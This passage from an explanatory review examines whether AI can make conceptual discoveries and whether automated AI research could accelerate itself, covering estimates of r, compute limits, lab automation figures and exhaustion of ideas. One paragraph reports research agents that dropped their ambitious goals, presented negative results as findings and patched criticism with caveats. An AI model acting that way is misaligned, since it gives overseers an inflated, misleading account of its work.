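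Wolf predicted that AI would soon find more elegant proofs than the best mathematicians, but he didn't think this would count as an achievement like Einstein's. He makes the same point about move 37, a famously surprising move that DeepMind's AlphaGo played against a Go champion in 2016. He considers the move a brilliant answer within the rules, but compares Einstein's achievement to inventing the game.

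*LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) explains what such an invention looks like, using Max Planck's work of 1900 on the light that hot objects give off. Classical physics gave every vibration of the light the same average energy. There is no limit to how many vibrations are possible at high frequencies, so the total energy came out infinite. Planck assumed that energy comes only in packets of size

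E = hν

where ν is the frequency and h is a constant. High-frequency packets are so large that they rarely occur. If one packet is ten times the classical average, the vibration carries only about 1/2,200 of the energy that classical physics gave it, and the total stays finite. Nobody could have deduced the packets from classical theory, because the theory didn't contain them. Planck needed abduction, which means inferring a new rule because it would explain a result that otherwise makes no sense.

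However, Planck built his new concept partly from existing ideas. He first found a formula that connected an older law with new measurements at low frequencies. To justify it, he borrowed a method from Ludwig Boltzmann, who had divided energy into small portions to count them and then let the portions shrink to nothing. Planck's formula worked only if the portions didn't shrink to nothing. CRISPR gene editing, one of Wolf's own examples, also put something known to a new use. If recombination can lead to new concepts, a system that is good at it may sometimes find them.

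Einstein's theory of gravity is a harder case. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* reports the argument that Newton's physics had no glaring failure to explain when Einstein began. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) cites Zahavy's view that language models struggle with jumps of this size, and adds that a new basic concept makes it possible to think of things that could not be thought of before.

Some critics believe that models can't form new hypotheses because they have no bodies and no direct experience of the world. *Abduction Without a Body?* (2026) answers that this claim could mean two things. It might mean that a scientist needs continuous contact with the physical world for every new hypothesis, which is a very strong requirement. If it means only that scientific concepts first came from people with bodies, language models already meet the requirement, because they learn from what those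 people wrote.

### Models that know only the past

Genewein and colleagues imagine a model that knows only pre-Newtonian science, as a way to distinguish forming concepts from inheriting them. Today's models learn about force and causality from human writing. The imagined model would lack calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism, and would have to invent them before it could reach general relativity.

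A model that knew only the science of Newton's time would probably fail to derive general relativity, as everyone alive then did. People took 228 years to get there from Newton's *Principia*, and they had telescopes, laboratories and each other's criticism. A fairer test would have the model attempt one step, such as finding Newton's law of gravitation from Kepler's account of the planets, or let it make new observations over a long period.

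Researchers have begun to run small versions of the experiment. AI Productivity's *Can an LLM Trained Only on Pre-1900 Text Rediscover Modern Physics?* describes a model that Michael Hla trained on about 22 billion tokens, or word fragments, of text from before 1900. He then trained versions of it to reason about observations that contradict nineteenth-century physics, such as radioactive decay and the light from hot objects. According to its published description, one version, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, scored 0.58 on a physics evaluation, and a later version did better.

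The score doesn't show that the model rediscovered quantum mechanics, because Hla already knew which observations would overturn classical physics and gave them to it. Recognising the important anomaly was a large part of the original work. Failure wouldn't prove much either, because the model has only 3.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), a tiny fraction of the number in leading systems.

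*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) made a larger model available in April 2026, with 13 billion parameters and trained only on text written before 1931. That text is too recent for the test Hassabis proposed, because Einstein had already published general relativity. But nobody had yet discovered nuclear fission or the structure of DNA, so researchers could test whether the model gets closer to either discovery when given the evidence available at the time. They would have to make sure that the training data contained no later text, such as a modern editor's preface to an old book.

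### Discoveries that contradicted expectations

Current models have been trained on too much for this kind of test to work on past discoveries, but they can still make new ones that surprise people. Anthropic's *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026) reports a result about gluons, the particles that carry the force holding atomic nuclei together. To predict what happens when gluons collide, physicists calculate quantities called amplitudes. They had long assumed that one class of amplitudes was zero in the simplest approximation. OpenAI and physicists from several universities showed that these amplitudes are not zero when the particles move in certain directions. GPT-5.2 conjectured the formula for them, and an internal OpenAI model proved it.

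The AI disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture also contradicted what many experts had believed. A system that only followed expert opinion would have kept trying to prove the conjecture. Wolf's complaint that models had produced no new knowledge by connecting unrelated facts is therefore out of date, as is the idea that they can only repeat the majority opinion in their training data.

AI is still largely untested against his higher standard, which is to create a new field or a new way of framing a problem. People had already defined gluon amplitudes and distances between points, and they chose the problems. This fits Tang and Yang's finding that agents propose new methods far more often than new questions. But a new method can contain a new concept, as Planck's did, and people may take years to recognise it. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis may contain new concepts, but mathematicians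 can't tell until they have extracted its ideas.

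## Whether AI research can sustain its own growth

A better way of training AI systems can be recognized as soon as somebody uses it, whereas a new concept in physics may take years to be recognized. Better training also adds to the supply of machine researchers, because the same computers can then run more copies, or more capable ones. Discoveries produce researchers more directly in AI research than in any other field, so it is the clearest test of whether machines could keep discovery growing by themselves. With a fixed number of computers, progress accelerates if r, the ratio λ/β, is above 1, and slows down if it is below 1.

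### Estimates of r

The main estimates come from a 2025 study by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who examined the history of three subfields of AI and got central values between 1.2 and 1.9. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) builds on these estimates. Its co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and employees of OpenAI and Anthropic.

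When efficiency improves at a steady rate, r equals that rate divided by the growth rate of the number of researchers. If efficiency doubled every year and the number of researchers doubled every two years, r would be 2. Ho and Whitfill measured efficiency by what it takes to train a system to a given level, and counted everyone who had published a paper in the subfield as a researcher.

Other economists and forecasters have made similar estimates. Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden studied computer vision, and Ege Erdil and colleagues studied chess programs. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, collects the results:

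| Field | Estimate by | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Computer vision | Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Computer chess | Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |

Ho and Whitfill's range for their remaining subfield runs from 0.38 to 2.71. Only the range for language models lies entirely above 1.

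The estimates may be too high because the supply of computers grew quickly over the same period. The Transformer, the 2017 network design behind today's language models, saves much more computation in large training runs than in small ones, so researchers with a fixed supply of computers would have gained less from it. The estimates could also be too low, because most leave out improvements made after a model's initial training. They also treat a better researcher as equivalent to a larger number of ordinary ones, although a brilliant researcher may solve problems that no number of mediocre ones could.

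Chan and colleagues calculate what would happen if the central estimates held after AI had taken over all AI research. Averaged over the three subfields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. Better software currently doubles training efficiency about every four and a half months. With these values, each doubling would take 76 percent as long as the one before. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as today.

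A λ of 1.40 is oddly high. It means doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, but duplicated work should keep λ at 1 or below. If λ is 1 and r stays the same, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months instead of 17. r matters far more. If it were 0.73, the bottom of Ho and Whitfill's range for computer vision, each doubling would take 29 percent longer than the last, and progress would keep slowing.

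The calculation starts from today's pace of research, so it leaves out any jump when AI first takes over the work, which could be large. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about ten trillion tokens a day. If a researcher's daily work takes 500,000 tokens, that capacity could do the work of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten.

However, the calculation ignores delays. Training a leading model can take three months or more, and at ten times today's speed, the field would make two and a half years' worth of progress in three months. Companies could keep improving an existing model instead of training a new one, but nobody knows how much they could improve it.

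### Whether computing power sets the limit

Machine researchers need computers both to think and to test their ideas. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimate how well research labour and computing power can replace each other, as measured by the elasticity of substitution, σ. In the wider economy, σ also determines how much weak links limit output.

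If σ is above 1, enough researchers can make up for a fixed supply of computers, for instance by designing better experiments and running fewer of them. Progress then accelerates whenever r is above 1. If σ is below 1, the fixed supply of computers limits research effort, however many researchers there are. Progress could then accelerate without limit only if ideas got easier to find as knowledge grew, in which case a constant number of human researchers would have been enough to cause an explosion. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible.

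One study uses figures on staff, wages and computing prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations, one per company per year. Its basic model puts σ, the elasticity of substitution between computing and labour, at 2.58. When computing became half as expensive relative to wages, the companies used about six times as much of it per researcher, which suggests that they could easily replace labour with computing.

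But AI models also grew much larger over those years, and researchers may need to test ideas on models close to the size of the latest one. Suppose the leading training run came to use six times as much computing while the price of computing halved relative to wages. A researcher with six times as much computing could then run only as many full-size experiments as before, and each would cost three times as much relative to wages. If companies keep running as many experiments when the cost rises, their researchers probably can't do without them.

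When Whitfill and Wu allow for the size of training runs in this way, their estimate of σ falls to −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments. More efficient algorithms wouldn't help, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and full training runs by the same proportion.

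The evidence doesn't settle which model is right. Allowing for the size of training runs completely changed the estimate, which should not have happened if raw computing power were what mattered. However, Whitfill and Wu's only data on how much computing goes to research came from a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024. They applied that ratio to every company and every year. This amounts to assuming that the number of full-size experiments a company could run never changed, which partly accounts for the low estimate.

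The question would matter less if small experiments predicted the results of large ones. Researchers could run a thousand times as many experiments if each were a thousandth of the size, but they would get that gain only once. To keep progress accelerating, they would have to learn from experiments that kept shrinking relative to the final model. Chan and colleagues think more research could plausibly improve such predictions, and machine researchers could work on this too.

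### Better researchers and more of them

Under the usual formula for r, enough weak researchers can match a strong one. Tadepalli points out that some number of first-year computer science students would then do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. To avoid this, Tadepalli separates capability, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, how much work it does on those tasks per computer.

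An explosion requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress. If only capability improves, the same computers have to cover more tasks, and the total amount of machine work doesn't grow. An explosion doesn't depend on full automation in this model, because people can keep some of the work forever as long as their share shrinks quickly enough.

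Tadepalli estimates that each year AI has become about 2.5 times as efficient and the research staff of leading companies has grown about 2.4-fold. On the model's logarithmic scale, the ratio of the two is 1.07, barely above the threshold of 1. If AI had become only 2.3 times as efficient each year, the ratio would have been below 1.

The estimate for capability uses measurements by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR times people on software and research tasks, then finds how long a task, measured by the time people take, an AI system can complete with a 50 percent success rate. That length has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes just under half of the growth to better software and the rest to more computing. By the model's estimate, each doubling lets AI take over about 60 percent of the research work that people still had to do. The resulting ratio is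 3.45, which is above 1, but the uncertainty range of 0.60 to 8.22 includes values below 1.

Both ratios were above 1 in 49 percent of 200,000 simulations that varied these inputs. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, since the data are too poor. Efficiency was the lower of the two ratios in 80 percent of the simulations, which is a firmer result. Better data on how quickly AI gets cheaper to run would therefore reduce the uncertainty more than better data on anything else in the model. Existing estimates of that rate differ tenfold. The model also leaves out the computers used to run experiments, so 49 percent is too high if researchers need full-size experiments.

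### What the laboratories measured

AI laboratories have begun to publish their own figures. Chan and colleagues report Anthropic's estimate that AI completed 26 percent of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1 percent in March. The company divided the work into 378 categories, weighted each by staff time and rated how far AI had taken it over. It has not published the categories or their ratings.

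The estimate describes who does the work, not how fast research goes. If AI did 26 percent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go about 35 percent faster. The true effect could be larger, because AI also helps with work that people lead.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday. An agent workday is eight hours of running time, whether the agent spends it on a useless experiment or finds an important bug. OpenAI expects overall progress to rise more slowly than such figures. The number of experiments per researcher was also the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, but researchers had far more computing power too.

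People still had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. OpenAI nevertheless says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction. It aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

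Chan and colleagues also quote Google as saying that it uses AI, to different degrees, in almost all work that involves writing code, technical design or research ideas. The statement describes how widely the company uses AI, but not how much of the work AI does or whether research has got faster.

None of this shows whether the models are improving faster. Agents can run for many hours and do a quarter of the work without speeding up that improvement, if the slow steps are in the rest of the work.

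The best evidence on results comes from outside the companies. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic for their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026). They estimate that, on well-specified tasks, the company's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous 18 months, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). The estimate drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, and is confident that faster growth in training computation doesn't explain it (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). Readers can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

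The pace of AI progress has nearly doubled before, without AI doing the research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90 percent acceleration to April 2024, around when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. METR itself thinks other causes probably played a part in late 2025.

Even if AI caused all of the latest acceleration, r could still be below 1, because adding machine researchers speeds up progress for a while at any value of r. Anthropic was also hiring people and installing computers, which could explain part of the acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The value of r determines whether it compounds. Chan and colleagues judged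 in September that AI's contribution had not yet reached the level at which progress would accelerate without outside help, but was probably approaching it.

People also disagree about how much progress would speed up if researchers worked faster. Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of overall progress this way would require making its staff roughly 40 times as productive, about ten times the gain it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that making researchers five times as fast would be enough. In the speed-up formula for weak links, a small difference in assumptions produces this large gap. A 40-fold speed-up doubles the pace if the researchers' own work takes up 51 percent of the time, and a fivefold speed-up does so if it takes up 63 percent.

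### Agents with an open question

Most tests of automated AI research give an agent a number to improve, such as the time it takes to train a small model. Agents have beaten expert human results on several such tasks. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on a less well-defined task. The agent had to write its own paper on the central question of each of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. It ran on Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use, additional computing credits, and web access. Those researchers then graded the agent's papers.

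The agents did all the engineering without help, but both papers were clear rejections, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed much the same directions as the human researchers. They tested their hypotheses on small datasets they had put together by hand or generated artificially, and presented the negative results as findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed course, although they finished with more than half of the model budget unspent.

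The agents also asked AI reviewers for feedback dozens of times, and none of the reviews of their own papers recommended acceptance. Many of the criticisms matched those the human graders later made. The agents responded by adding caveats to the text instead of designing better experiments. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the studies with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, nearly all the same failures appeared.

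Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who argued that AI could slow science, took part in the study. Stronger models have since come out. Still, the scores were far too low for bias to explain easily, and the agents failed at the same kind of planning that OpenAI's researchers rarely delegate.

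AI research might accelerate without this skill. The estimates of r measure training efficiency, which is a number that an agent can try to improve. Many past gains in efficiency came from small changes that researchers could test directly. It is much less clear that agents could reach a new design like the Transformer by testing small changes, because somebody has to keep working on an unproven idea while established methods still score better.

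### Breakthroughs that use up ideas

Growth models usually assume that how hard ideas are to find depends on the ideas themselves. Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* that it also depends on which approaches researchers pursue. Each big success in AI draws people away from other approaches, and the next breakthrough may need ingredients from the approaches they abandoned.

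A study of 7.2 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025 treated every noun in the titles and abstracts as an idea. A noun entered the count once it had appeared in at least ten papers in each of two consecutive years, and dropped out after failing to do so for three years. The share of new ideas jumped and then declined twice, first after AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the deep learning boom in 2012, and again after the Transformer in 2017.

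The total number of active ideas followed an S-shaped curve after each breakthrough, levelling off at a higher ceiling than before. It then fell below that ceiling, modestly after AlexNet and severely after the Transformer. The curve seems to be bending down again after large language models, although Lu and colleagues say too few years have passed since 2022 for a definite claim. They found a similar cycle in structural biology after advances in electron microscopy and after AlphaFold.

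Researchers' attention narrowed at the same time. Keyword concentration stayed near 0.26 for decades, then rose to 0.33 within eight years of the Transformer's introduction, on a scale from 0 (all prominent keywords are equally common) to 1 (one keyword accounts for all uses). More than half of the researchers' moves between AI, computer systems and theory were into AI.

If the argument is right, β is not a constant, and millions of copies of one model could make it rise faster than human researchers do. The copies share the same training, and Tang and Yang found that research agents tend to propose less varied ideas than people do. A company could instruct its copies to work on different methods, but it would then make less progress on whichever method was currently working best.

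Nouns are a crude measure of ideas, however. The count includes fashionable names for old methods and misses new ways of combining familiar concepts. The latest decline may also be partly an artefact, because the data end in December 2025 and a noun that first became common that year can't yet have met the two-year requirement. Leading companies also keep much of their research secret, so new ideas may be spreading inside them without appearing in any abstract.

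AI systems improved faster during the years in which Lu and colleagues found that ideas were running out. By Epoch AI's measure, the best models gained almost twice as much in the last two years it examined as in the two before. This is good evidence that the current approach is still producing gains, but little evidence about where the next approach will come from. The current one, neural networks, came from a minority of researchers who worked on it for decades while most of the field dismissed it.
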